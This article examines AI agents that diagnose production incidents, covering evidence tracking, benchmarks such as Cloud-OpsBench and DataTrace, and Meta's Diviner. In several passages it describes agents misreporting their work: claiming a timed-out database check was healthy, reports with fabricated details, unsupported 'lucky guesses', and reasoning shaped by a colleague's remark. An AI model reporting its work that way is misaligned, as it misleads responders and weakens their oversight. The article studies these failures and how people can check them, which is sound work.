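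The system also shares information between sessions. Before an agent reports a problem to another team, it checks a common tracker. The tracker accepts a new entry only if no other agent has already made it, so ten agents that notice the same failure file one report.

Sharing lessons has been harder. The system stores each correction once and adds it to every later session. Somarouthu admits that the step that captures lessons once accepted any pending text, so a remark nobody meant as a lesson could have become a rule for every later investigation. If a frustrated responder writes "it's always the batch job" on the payment ticket, colleagues can disagree there. But if the system stores that comment as a lesson, every later session will start with the batch job as a suspect, and several sessions may then seem to confirm one another.

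The team handles new playbooks more carefully, with the agent drafting them and engineers reviewing them. A correction that affects every future session deserves at least as much review, and it should be labeled with its author and the incident it came from. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* describes another Amazon system, in which the agent and engineers share the runbook itself. The agent guides an operator through the written steps, evaluates the outcome and suggests edits where it finds gaps. The study covered 232 production incidents over 17 weeks. Because the lessons are in an ordinary runbook, engineers can read and correct them, and can still use them if the agent is unavailable.

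### Investigation threads and incident records

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent keeps each investigation in a thread with its own link. According to Microsoft's product documentation page *Automate Incident Response*, a colleague who opens the link sees the agent's full reasoning trail and the evidence it collected. Microsoft suggests sharing the link during an incident call, citing it in the post-incident review, or sending it to a colleague for a second opinion. Anyone who opens the link needs access to the agent, which could be a problem for suppliers or outside auditors.

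Microsoft also advertises that an engineer who used to open five or more tools now opens none and is "reviewing conclusions, not raw metrics." This saves time when the agent is right. But in the payment incident, the responder needs the raw metrics to see that payments fail equally often on the old and new versions. Including these figures in the thread helps only if someone looks at them before approving the rollback.

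Datadog, another monitoring company, adds its agent, Bits, to the engineers' existing conversation. Maher, Rodman and Sandu write in *Accelerate investigations with AI in Datadog Incident Response* that Bits appears in the incident's list of responders and posts updates in a chat thread as it works. Bits can use a graph shared in Slack, a summary of the incident call or a linked runbook. When this information is scattered, they write, AI tools often fill the gaps with assumptions. The incident's overview page keeps the full investigation alongside the timeline of what people did.

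This arrangement makes it easier to disagree with the agent's findings. The database engineer in the payment incident could reply to the agent's finding where the other responders would see it. With a separate thread, somebody has to share the link first and then bring any objection back to the main discussion. But an agent that reads the responders' conversation can pick up their guesses, which makes it less useful as an independent check.

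A responder who joins an incident late can ask Datadog for a summary that only they can see, Maher and colleagues explain. This keeps the channel quiet, but nobody else can correct a mistake in the summary. Summaries of incident calls are easier to correct because Datadog posts them to the timeline and the team's channels about every ten minutes.

Datadog's Agent Trace view shows the tools Bits called, the data it queried and its intermediate analysis, next to a tree of the hypotheses it considered. A responder can start with a doubtful branch of the tree and look up the relevant step in the trace. Datadog's *Investigate issues* explains that Bits forms hypotheses before querying telemetry to test them, so the tree and the trace should be reasonably easy to match. These descriptions all come from vendors' documentation, which doesn't measure how often responders use the features to catch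 a wrong diagnosis.

### When a better tool hides the query

Giving engineers and agents the same basic query tools makes findings easy to check, but agents may not use those tools well. Snowflake tested this with Observe, its monitoring product. It gave Claude Opus 4.7 56 questions, such as which datasets covered the payment service and why an advertising service was failing. The model answered each question three times with each set of tools, for 168 runs per set. GPT-5.4 scored the answers against known good ones on a five-point scale, and four or five counted as a pass.

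| Tools available to the agent | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Raw queries and keyword search | 7.8% |
| The same, plus tools that identify services and customers and locate their data | 26.2% |
| The full set, which adds tools that report service health and dependencies | 69.0% |
| The full set without the tool that identifies services and customers | 54.8% |
| The full set without the tool that locates their data | 51.2% |

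The health and dependency tools made the largest difference. With them, an agent can ask in one call whether checkout is healthy, and the tool does the calculation. The full set of tools cut the average number of tool calls from 15 to 6, and both time and token use by 58%. In one example, an agent with only the raw tools correctly found that checkout was slow. With the full set, it also found that the orders database had run out of available connections, a fault much like the one suspected in the payment incident.

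The gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. Snowflake chose the questions, and the new tools can answer some of them in one call. It also uses the same tests to decide whether to accept changes to those tools, giving it many chances to fit the tools to the tests. The judge graded whether the answers were right, but not whether an engineer could check them. Even so, 7.8% is so poor that a team would struggle to justify raw queries as its agent's only tools.

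When a tool returns only "checkout is unhealthy", a responder can't see what failure rate counts as unhealthy or whether the calculation includes retries. They also can't make a small change to the query, which is often the best next step. For example, if the tool reports that 500 of 500 connections are in use, the responder wants to see those connections grouped by program. If the tool's definition of health is wrong, every agent that calls it will repeat the mistake.

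Snowflake's tools address part of this problem by returning the dataset, metric and time window along with the answer, so an agent can then query the underlying telemetry. The command-line tool for engineers uses the same interfaces as the agents, so engineers and agents can still share high-level tools. The responder also needs to see the query itself, including its filters and thresholds, and whether it finished. They can then repeat the calculation or edit it to answer the next question.

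Grafana Labs' *Introducing o11y-bench* shows how such a check works. In this benchmark for monitoring agents, software checks a number the model reports by running a reference query against the same data. For example, if the model says that 95% of requests finished within about 2.3 seconds, the software calculates the figure and compares the two. A responder has no reference query during a live incident, but could rerun the agent's own query and compare the result with the number the agent reported. Grafana Labs also sells an investigation tool whose reports include each agent's exact queries and evidence, plus a log of raw events for reproducing any step.

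A responder who can read a query has a chance to notice that it measures the wrong thing, which rerunning it would not reveal. For example, a query that counts payment attempts will return 30% every time, even if the responder wanted the share of lost payments. To keep the output short, the tool could show the answer on one line and link to the query.

It also helps if the agent can query the data without going through another language model. Snowflake's *Connect AI Agents to Your Telemetry with the Observe MCP Server* explains that the company removed such a model from its MCP server, mainly to save time and money. The change should also make findings easier to reproduce, since an intermediate model might turn the same request into a different query each time.

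### Findings passed from one agent to another

The query is even easier to lose when one agent gets its information from another. In December 2025, New Relic connected its MCP server to AWS DevOps Agent, now called Ops Agent. When an alert fired, the AWS agent called the server and could receive a finished root cause analysis. The analysis arrives as a tool call result, just as a log line or a metric does, so an agent could easily record another system's finding as an evidence item.

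A year later, New Relic (2026) announced that its agents and AWS's could investigate incidents together, "with minimal human oversight", by exchanging information to test hypotheses and isolate causes. The integration is in public preview. According to DQ Channels, New Relic's agents can share application metrics, events, logs and traces, while AWS's can share AWS activity histories, access policies and service information. Combining these is sensible because a fault in an application may come from an infrastructure change that the application's own monitoring doesn't cover.

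Two agents can repeat one observation and appear to confirm each other. Suppose an application agent in the payment incident sees the 14:02 release in a deployment log and writes, "The release probably caused the failures." An infrastructure agent receives this sentence, finds the same release in its own change history and reports that two sources support a rollback. Both agents are relying only on the timing. The infrastructure agent has confirmed that the release happened but has no new evidence about whether it caused the failures.

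Honeycomb (2026) advertises that its agents link every finding to its source. When the source is another agent, that link has to lead all the way back to the telemetry. A finding should therefore carry at least the following information when it moves between agents:

| Information | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original evidence item, including its query | Deployment log, 14:00 to 14:05 | The responder can read the claim but not check it |
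| An identifier that stays the same at every step | Evidence item 17 | Two agents count one observation twice |
| The agent that made the finding and the role it used | Application agent, read-only role | Nobody can tell what data the agent was unable to see |
| Whether it is an observation or an inference | Inferred from timing | A guess looks like a measurement |
| Any check that failed | The query about database connections timed out | The next agent assumes that someone checked the connections |

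A link may not be enough if it leads to another company's product. The responder might have an AWS account but no New Relic account, so the finding should also include a copy of the query result.

ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS's new IAM for Agents gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. This can help a responder find out which agent made a claim, but not what the claim was based on, so the evidence still has to accompany the claim.

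Agents can also hand work to each other through a record that people already read. LaunchDarkly, which makes software for controlling the release of new features, uses three agents with narrow jobs to handle alerts and failed deployments. The agents communicate through Jira, a ticketing system. An engineer can open the ticket and see what one agent told the next, which is much harder when agents exchange messages directly.

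This is especially useful when the next agent writes a repair. In a workflow AWS describes, its diagnostic agent proposes a mitigation, which a second agent, Kiro, receives as a prompt. Kiro then changes the code or configuration and opens a pull request, which a developer must approve. The developer can see what Kiro changed in the pull request, but they also need the diagnosis and the queries behind it to judge whether the change will end the incident.

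## Why a well-supported finding can be wrong and a correct one unsupported

Suppose the payment incident is over and the team has found the cause. The 14:02 release kept opening database connections without returning them, until all 500 were in use. The agent's first report correctly blamed the release, and the rollback it recommended would have worked. But the agent had relied only on the timing, which fitted the batch job equally well. A more careful agent with much better evidence could have wrongly blamed the batch job.

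### Correct, grounded, useful and faithful

Four properties of a finding are easy to confuse:

- **Correct:** the cause it names is the actual cause.
- **Grounded:** the cited evidence supports the claim, whether or not the claim is true.
- **Useful:** it helps the responder choose a better next step while there is still time to take it.
- **Faithful:** the reasons the agent gives are the ones that produced its answer.

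The examples below all assume that the release was the cause.

| What the agent reports | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "The release caused this, because it came just before the failures." | Correct | Grounded: the batch job also came just before |
| "The batch job holds 440 of the 500 connections." The agent counted connections by database account, but the release had gone out with the batch job's account by mistake. | Grounded | Correct |
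| "Cause unknown. Both versions fail equally often and every connection is in use, so find out which servers hold them." | Useful | Correct: it names no cause |
| The agent identifies the leak at 14:40, after the responder has already rolled back. | Correct | Useful |
| "I blame the release because of the timing." The timing really did decide the answer. | Faithful | Grounded |
| The agent cites the 440 connections, but it had settled on the batch job when it read a colleague's remark that "it's always the batch job". | Grounded | Faithful |

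During the incident, a responder can check whether a finding is grounded by rerunning the query. They often can't check whether it is correct until the repair, and even a successful repair can be misleading evidence. If the rollback restarts the payment servers, it closes their connections, so payments would recover for a while even if the release had no fault.

Faithfulness is the hardest to check, because no database query can show what influenced the model. Someone would have to rerun the investigation without the colleague's remark and see whether the answer changed. A partial check that takes less work is to compare the agent's written reasoning with its conclusion. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a judging module that rejects an answer if the reasoning supports a different one. It also rejects an answer, even a correct one,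 if the model disputes the user's belief in its reasoning and then adopts that belief anyway.

This would catch an agent that blames the batch job to agree with the responder even though its analysis rules the job out, but not one that picks its answer first and then writes a consistent justification. Even if the evidence supports the second agent's answer this time, the same remark from the responder could lead it to the same answer in the next incident without that evidence.

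### When the evidence fits more than one cause

When Anthropic's cache broke, Claude read the graphs accurately, and its only mistake was inferring a surge in demand. InfoQ's summary of Palcuie's talk similarly describes AI as superhuman at observing logs and traces but still weak at telling causation from correlation.

Evidence $E$ favours hypothesis $A$ over hypothesis $B$ only if it is more likely under $A$:

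$$\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}>1.$$

A surge in demand and a failed cache would both double requests, so the graph is about equally likely under either explanation and can't be used to choose between them. The cache's hit rate, the share of lookups it can answer, would probably show which one happened. A responder should therefore check each claim in a report separately. A report that says "requests doubled at 14:05 because demand rose" may have excellent evidence for the doubling and almost none for the cause.

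An agent can reason well and still reach a wrong diagnosis. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes a way to sort an agent's failures. A second agent receives the correct answer and tries to build a chain of evidence leading to it from the anomalies in the data. The failure counts as a "reasoning gap" if the second agent succeeds and as "data ambiguity" if it doesn't.

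Claude's mistake would count as a reasoning gap if the cache's hit rate was available. Blaming the batch job in the payment incident would count as data ambiguity if the database recorded only account names and the agent had no other way to identify the programs. Two site reliability engineers agreed with the labels in the study, but an agent that already knows the answer may find a chain that nobody could reasonably have found during the outage.

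### Correct diagnoses in Cloud-OpsBench

Most tests of diagnosis agents score only the final answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, also score the evidence. They injected 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration applications, a shop and a railway ticketing service, running on Kubernetes. After checking that each fault had taken effect, they saved the responses that 12 diagnostic tools would give, so each agent could choose its own queries while investigating the same incident.

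For each case, annotators listed the facts needed to establish the cause, which they call milestones. The benchmark calculates three measures from them:

- **Milestone coverage** is the degree to which the agent collected the required facts, from 0 to 1.
- **Evidence closure rate** is the share of cases in which the agent collected a complete set.
- **Evidence-order consistency** is milestone coverage with credit only for facts that the agent established, or confirmed again, after the facts they depend on.

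In one case, a shipping service had stopped receiving requests. A Kubernetes service finds its servers by their label. This one was looking for `shipping_service`, with an underscore, but the servers were labeled `shippingservice`. The agent saw that the service had no servers behind it, read the label the service was looking for, and correctly reported a mismatch without ever checking the servers' actual label.

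For this kind of fault, the annotation requires milestone $M_1$, that the service has no servers behind it. The agent must also establish either $M_4$, a configuration file showing both labels, or the combination of $M_2$, the label the service looks for, and $M_3$, the label on the servers:

$$M_1 \wedge \big[M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)\big].$$

Facts that must all be present contribute their average, and alternatives contribute the better of their scores. The agent established $M_1$ and $M_2$, so

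$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1+\max\left(0,\ \frac{1+0}{2}\right)}{2}=0.75.$$

The case gets no credit for closure because the set is incomplete. The missing label also matters for the repair, because without it the responder knows what the service is looking for but not what it should be looking for.

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models. The results for two of them show opposite problems.

| Model and application | Correct | Correct, evidence incomplete | Wrong, evidence complete |
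|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 68% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, ticketing | 68% | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, shop | 42% | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, ticketing | 25% | 3.9% | 18.1% |

These are all shares of all cases, so almost half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses for the shop lacked part of the evidence. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, often collected all the required facts but still named the wrong cause. Those wrong answers were not grounded either, because the facts supported a different cause.

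A benchmark like this could penalise agents for taking a valid shortcut that the annotators overlooked. Wang and colleagues checked for this by auditing 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to the faulty setting or resource. In another 22%, it had guessed from evidence that left other causes open. Only 5% followed a valid route that the annotators had missed.

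Guessing is easier in this benchmark than in a real incident because the agent is given a list of possible components and fault types. In one case, the agent saw response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly reported an artificial delay in the code. It never opened the code, which contained an instruction to sleep for three seconds. An artificial delay is a natural choice from a list, but few responders to a real incident would suspect it first.

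More thorough investigation helped. With the same model, GLM-5.1, a simple agent loop diagnosed 55% of the ticketing faults and collected complete evidence in 38%. When Wang and colleagues ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it diagnosed 67% and collected complete evidence in 81%, using about 58% more tokens. The software around the model can evidently change how well it supports its answers much more than how often they are right.

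*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap with a different method. The study used 500 injected faults and worked forward from each known fault to reconstruct its path to the visible symptoms. Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct faulty service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. This gap of 14.5 percentage points means that about 19% of the cases with a correct service lacked a verified path. Naming one correct service is also a lenient test, and agents identified the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases.

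### Lucky guesses in DataTrace

The size of the gap depends on what counts as enough evidence. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, set a threshold of half. Their benchmark covers data pipelines, chains of calculations in which a fault may surface several steps from its origin. Each case has a reference path $\pi^*$, the set of tables and other objects that lead from the fault towards the symptom. If $V$ is the set of objects the agent opened, then

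$$\text{evidence recall}=\frac{|V\cap\pi^*|}{|\pi^*|}.$$

A correct answer with a recall below 0.5 is a "lucky guess". In the paper's worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of \$124 million instead of \$127 million because the pipeline used the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One traced the error through the payments and revenue tables, and its recall is 1. The other read little more than the dashboard figure and a build log, and its recall is one third.

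On average, seven proprietary models found the right cause in 48% of runs, and 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. Stronger models were right far more often, but lucky guesses made up only a slightly smaller share of their correct answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, 68.8%, and 14.8% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest, 19.5%, and 16% of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

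All 75 lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message. When a number was wrong but no error appeared, as in the exchange-rate example, all 105 correct diagnoses had enough evidence. An error message can name the broken column, so the agent can repeat the name without opening anything else. "Lucky" is rather harsh, because an error message is evidence too, but a responder would still want the agent to confirm that the fault began in the named column.

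Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their measure records which objects an agent opened, not whether it used them. The measure also has only one reference path per case, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a valid shortest route and still fall below the threshold. An agent could raise its recall just by opening everything, so they also measure precision, the share of opened objects that are on the path.

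In a training experiment, a model rewarded for covering the evidence behind correct answers improved its accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers with enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference paths instead lowered accuracy to 17.1%, and more than half of the remaining correct answers were lucky guesses.

### How Meta's Diviner investigates

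These benchmarks use faults whose cause the testers already know. Meta's Diviner works on real incidents in the infrastructure behind the company's recommendations and rankings, and Ghosh and colleagues report that it has supported several thousand of them. Its four stages are Encode, Execute, Evaluate and Adapt.

In the Encode stage, software condenses each reviewed incident into a short "failure signature" that records its context, symptoms, cause, distinguishing evidence and mitigation. It indexes the symptoms separately from the causes, so Diviner can find an old incident that looked the same even if it had a different cause. Engineers who own a service add "skills", which are instructions for single checks, and workflows that combine these checks into a full investigation.

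The Execute stage begins when an alert or incident triggers Diviner. A coordinating agent, the Lead, establishes which services are affected and since when, then adapts a suitable workflow into a plan. The Lead gives each question to a separate worker agent, which receives only that question, the relevant context, one skill and the necessary tools. The worker returns structured observations instead of its whole transcript. When the Lead proposes a cause, a review agent checks the cited evidence and turns any unsupported claim into a new question. If time runs out, Diviner returns a partial assessment that lists the gaps. Diviner only advises, and people decide on the repair.

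Ordinary software controls what Diviner may count as evidence during this stage:

- Every record must include the query's target and time range, the system that answered, the worker and skill that asked, and the outcome of the call.
- Every observation, not just an empty result, must come from a valid query of the intended target and time range.
- Text written by a model never becomes evidence, so one agent can't cite another's summary as an observation.
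- Past incidents can suggest a hypothesis, but only current data can support it.
- Tools don't reuse stored results by default, because old telemetry could pass for current data.

These rules stop an agent from treating a timeout as a sign that a database is healthy, but as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, the agent can still ask the wrong question or misread a valid answer. For example, the count of 440 connections under the batch job's account would pass every rule.

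In the Evaluate stage, another model compares the saved investigation with the cause that responders confirmed after the incident. The Adapt stage groups recurring weaknesses and drafts changes, such as a new skill for a missing check. Diviner replays old incidents with and without each change, and the owner of the skill or workflow decides whether to adopt it. In more than 100 rounds, the process proposed about 30 new skills. Owners approved 90% of the proposals that passed the replay and reached them. Ghosh and colleagues say this doesn't yet show that the changes improve later investigations.

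### Why 80% grounded can go with 45% exact

Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. A useful direction narrows the search towards the right subsystem or mechanism. The average groundedness score was 80%.

The first two figures are shares of cases. The third is an average mark for investigation quality, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the reports were fully supported. The judging model assesses whether the claims and each change in a hypothesis's status follow from evidence with the right source, scope, time range and outcome. An investigation loses marks for unsupported details, contradictions, misuse of failed queries, unreliable elimination of a hypothesis, repeated work and inconsistent time ranges.

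Suppose Diviner makes ten claims about the payment incident. Nine are well supported, including the equal failure rates and the full set of connections. The tenth, that the release is not involved, goes beyond the evidence and leads Diviner to blame the batch job. If the judge weighted each claim equally, the report would score 90% for groundedness but get the exact cause wrong. A report that stopped at "cause unknown" could score 100% for groundedness and also get no credit for the exact cause.

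Scores also vary a lot by type of failure. Ghosh and colleagues list eight categories, including these five:

| Cause of the incident | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic, scaling and load | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Code deployments and defects | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Memory leaks and resource saturation | 30% | 45% | 66% |
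| Experiment rollouts | 25% | 36% | 62% |

The overall groundedness figure is hard to reconcile with the category scores. None is above 80%, and seven of the eight are between 61% and 74%. They could average 80% only if nearly every incident were an infrastructure failure, but then the exact-cause rate would be close to 55%. The overall figure presumably includes incidents that the category scores leave out. For a leak introduced by a release, like the one in the payment incident, a groundedness score of about 66% is a better guide than the overall figure.

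Two experts checked the judging model by scoring a sample of cases without seeing its marks, but Ghosh and colleagues don't publish the rate of agreement. Wang, Liu and colleagues report in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that models used as judges sometimes reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons.

In a controlled comparison on past incidents, Ghosh and colleagues gave the same alerts to Claude alone and to Claude inside Diviner. Diviner raised the exact-cause score by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20) and cut the average running time by 52%. Groundedness was 3 points lower with Diviner, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, which is surprising given how many rules Diviner has about evidence. The reason may be that Claude rarely misused failed queries even without Diviner and lost most of its marks by overinterpreting valid results, which the rules don't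 prevent. The experiment tested Diviner only as a whole, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

### Whether Diviner shortened incidents

The controlled comparison measured how long the agent ran. Ghosh and colleagues also measured the time from detecting an incident to mitigating it. Among teams that had written their own skills and workflows for Diviner, this time was about 52% shorter for incidents with Diviner's help (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). For teams without this preparation, the reduction was between zero and about 10%. The controlled comparison also found a difference of about 52%, which is a coincidence.

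Nobody assigned incidents to Diviner at random, and the confidence interval reflects only chance variation. Ghosh and colleagues mention differences in adoption, types of incident, staffing and monitoring as possible explanations. The mix of incidents could matter a lot, because the median mitigation time varies more than tenfold between and within categories of cause. Responders can end some incidents by reverting a change but have to retrain a model to end others. If teams used Diviner more often for incidents they could end by reverting a change, those incidents would have been shorter even without it.

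Writing a workflow may also have helped by itself, because engineers have to agree on what to check and in what order, and they could then follow the same steps faster without an agent. Teams probably write workflows for failures they see often, which they are also learning to fix. But some very short incidents may have ended before anyone called Diviner, and these would count as unassisted and make Diviner look worse than it is.

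Diviner probably saves some time. It produces its first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes and its final conclusion after about 15. For an alert at 14:05, the conclusion would arrive at about 14:20, by which time the responder may have already rolled back. Meta now also starts Diviner from earlier, more sensitive alerts, so its output is available a median of about half an hour sooner. To find out how much of the 52% is due to Diviner, Meta could withhold Diviner's reports in a random selection of less serious incidents and compare mitigation times within each team.

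### What the tool log shows and what it leaves out

If the agent says "I checked the database and it was healthy", the responder can check the log of its tool calls, which might show that the database query timed out. Ordinary software records the query and the result when each call runs, so the log is stronger evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account, provided the agent has no permission to edit it. In Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues score the recorded calls and results instead of the agent's description of its reasoning.

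The log can also reveal invented details in an otherwise correct report. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which studied much older models, tested a system that retrieved similar past incidents and answered without explicit reasoning. Ten of its 38 correct diagnoses contained fabricated details. A responder who saw that the cause was right might have trusted the rest of the report too.

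Even a complete log of tool calls is an incomplete account of the investigation. It shows that the agent received a result, but not whether the result affected its answer. It may also leave out text that reached the model another way, such as a colleague's comment or a note in its standing instructions. A genuine entry can also mislead. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port. The connection failed, as it should have, and the agent could mistake its own error for a symptom of the incident.

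The hardest omission to notice is a query the agent never made. In DataTrace, GPT-5 named the right type of fault but the wrong table, and it never opened an incident report stating that "the link to account is not populated." None of the models opened query plans, which describe how a database will carry out a query, in more than 12% of runs. Sometimes the agent can't make the query because the data isn't available. Ghosh and colleagues attribute Diviner's weak results on experiment rollouts partly to missing data on when each experiment reached which users.

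Benchmarks can detect a missing query because someone who knows the cause has listed the facts an agent should collect. A responder has no such list during a live incident. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) proposes two partial substitutes: a self-audit before the investigation starts, and a profile of the available data before the agent writes its first query, so it can see which kinds of evidence it might overlook.

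A written plan also helps, because the responder can compare it with the log. If the payment team's workflow includes "list the servers holding database connections" and the log has no completed call for that step, the responder can see the gap before anyone approves a repair. The comparison won't reveal a missing step if nobody put it in the workflow.

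## Checking a finding independently under time pressure

Suppose the agent in the payment incident has followed its workflow and every call in its log has finished. It reports that the batch job holds 440 of the 500 database connections, and it recommends pausing the job. The release actually holds those connections, through the batch job's account, but nobody has noticed yet. Payments are still failing at a rate of 9%, and if the report is right, more payments will be lost every minute the responder spends checking it.

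Engineers use "checking" to mean at least three things: the responder reruns the agent's query, tests its hypothesis with other data, or investigates before seeing its answer. None of these guarantees independence by itself, because a check is independent only to the extent that its errors don't come from the same hypotheses, data or reasoning as the agent's errors.

### What each kind of check can catch

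Rerunning the query takes a minute or less if the report links to it. The rerun will expose a number that the agent invented or miscopied, a timeout that it mistook for an empty result, or a change in the situation since the agent looked. Here the database returns 440 again, so the responder has confirmed the count but still doesn't know whether the account name identifies the right program.

The responder tests the hypothesis with other data by asking what else would have to be true if it were right. If the batch job holds 440 connections, most of them should come from the machine that runs the job. Many databases record the network address at the other end of each connection, and in this case the addresses belong to payment servers running the new release. This one query refutes the finding and points to the new release as the cause. It is an independent check because the address doesn't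 depend on the account. A graph of connections per account over time would have repeated the error while looking like new evidence, because it relies on the same misleading field.

A second engineer, or a new agent session without the first agent's notes or stored lessons, can also start from the alert without reading the first agent's report. They may think of a cause that the first agent never considered, and its answer can't influence them. This is the slowest check, and it doesn't protect against bad telemetry. An engineer who starts from scratch and also counts connections by account will blame the batch job too.

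| Check | What it shares with the agent's work | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the query | Hypothesis, data and query | Invented numbers, failed or partial queries | A query that measures the wrong thing, a misleading field |
| Test with other data | Hypothesis | A faulty source, a coincidence in timing | A rival cause that predicts the same observation |
| Investigate before seeing the answer | Often the data | Missing suspects, missing queries, a conclusion the agent reached too early | Faults in telemetry that both investigators read |

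A small version of the blind investigation takes almost no time. While the agent works, the responder can write down the cause they most suspect and the query that would rule it out. Once the agent posts its diagnosis in the incident channel, anyone who reads it can no longer investigate blind, so a team that wants a fresh view from another engineer should send that person the symptoms before they read the diagnosis.

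### When a second opinion repeats the first

Suppose each of two models misdiagnoses 20% of incidents. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of incidents. Now suppose that misleading telemetry defeats both of them together in 10% of incidents, and that each makes its own separate mistakes in one ninth of the rest. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but both are wrong in

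$$0.10+0.90\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2\approx 11\%$$

of incidents. Adding a third model of the same kind would cut the figure from 4% to 0.8% if the errors were independent, but only from 11% to about 10% with the shared telemetry. A panel of several models, such as the one Amazon's Kiro team uses, can therefore remove mistakes peculiar to one model and leave the shared ones almost untouched. The shared ones are also more convincing, because models that read the same bad source will tend to name the same wrong cause.

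People with similar backgrounds can share blind spots too. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) asked two raters to score ten diagnoses by an incident agent on three criteria. The raters worked separately, and 25 of their 30 scores matched. A practising on-call engineer then lowered at least four of the matching scores. In one report, the agent had told the responder to inspect the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although none of the report's evidence concerned Vault.

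A second model can also repeat an error from the notes it receives. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this in October with code audits. They gave eleven language model configurations from four vendors C and C++ functions, some with a security flaw and some with the flaw repaired. The functions came with notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false claims that a safety check existed or was missing. For example, one note cited a check on line 12, but that line only returned an error code.

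False assurances made the models miss more real flaws than true notes about the same operations did. Detection fell by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a later replication. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they sometimes raised it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the same model in a separate call just to check the claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually recognise a false assurance, but often hadn't checked. An incident agent might likewise leave a note such as "the connection pool is healthy" unchecked, because the note suggests that somebody has already checked the pool.

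Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, with a gain of 18 points, but on new functions the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Using a separate call to check the claims against the code worked better. When the auditing model also received a list of the claims that the code contradicted, the DeepSeek model's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on functions that Liu and Gao had set aside for the test. A second model improved by only 6 points, which could be chance.

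Liu and Gao also had the model reach a verdict before seeing the notes and then reconsider. This helped it use true notes but did little to protect it from false assurances. Forming an opinion first may therefore offer less protection than it seems if an investigator then accepts the other investigator's claims without checking them.

Incidents are probably harder than this, because the models had the whole function in front of them and a false note always contradicted something they could read. A second agent in an incident has to fetch its evidence, which may be misleading. Liu and Gao planted the false notes and tested the models one at a time, so they didn't measure how often two models make the same mistake in the same case. But false assurances misled most of the replication models more than false alarms did, which is a good reason to withhold the first agent's conclusions from a panel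 until its members have reached their own.

### How people respond to good and bad predictions

A responder who can see the raw data may still follow the agent. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They did better the higher they rated emergencies and the lower they rated the other cases.

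The experiment had four conditions: no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations on the patient's data, or both. Participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are changes in performance based on the concern ratings, so a figure above 100% doesn't mean every decision was wrong. The loss is still much larger than the gain. Participants misjudged cases they handled easily without AI, and didn't reliably recognise which predictions were wrong.

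Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Rayo explains in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away."

An incident report with a named cause at the top and graphs underneath has much the same layout as what the nurses saw. But a responder can run a new query that contradicts the agent, whereas the nurses could only study the data they had. Most participants were students, and rating a patient on a scale is simpler than choosing among many possible causes. I don't expect the percentages to carry over to incidents, though the asymmetry might. Morey and colleagues argue that organisations should test people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor AI output, because an average can hide the cases in which the AI does the most damage.

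Results were more encouraging in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers. Each worker saw eight factual claims with an AI's verdict and level of certainty. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Some workers also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. The workers had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

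Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these choices, but it affected how much people read. Of those without a written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those given each of the two kinds of written explanation. People evidently treated the explanation as a partial substitute for the evidence.

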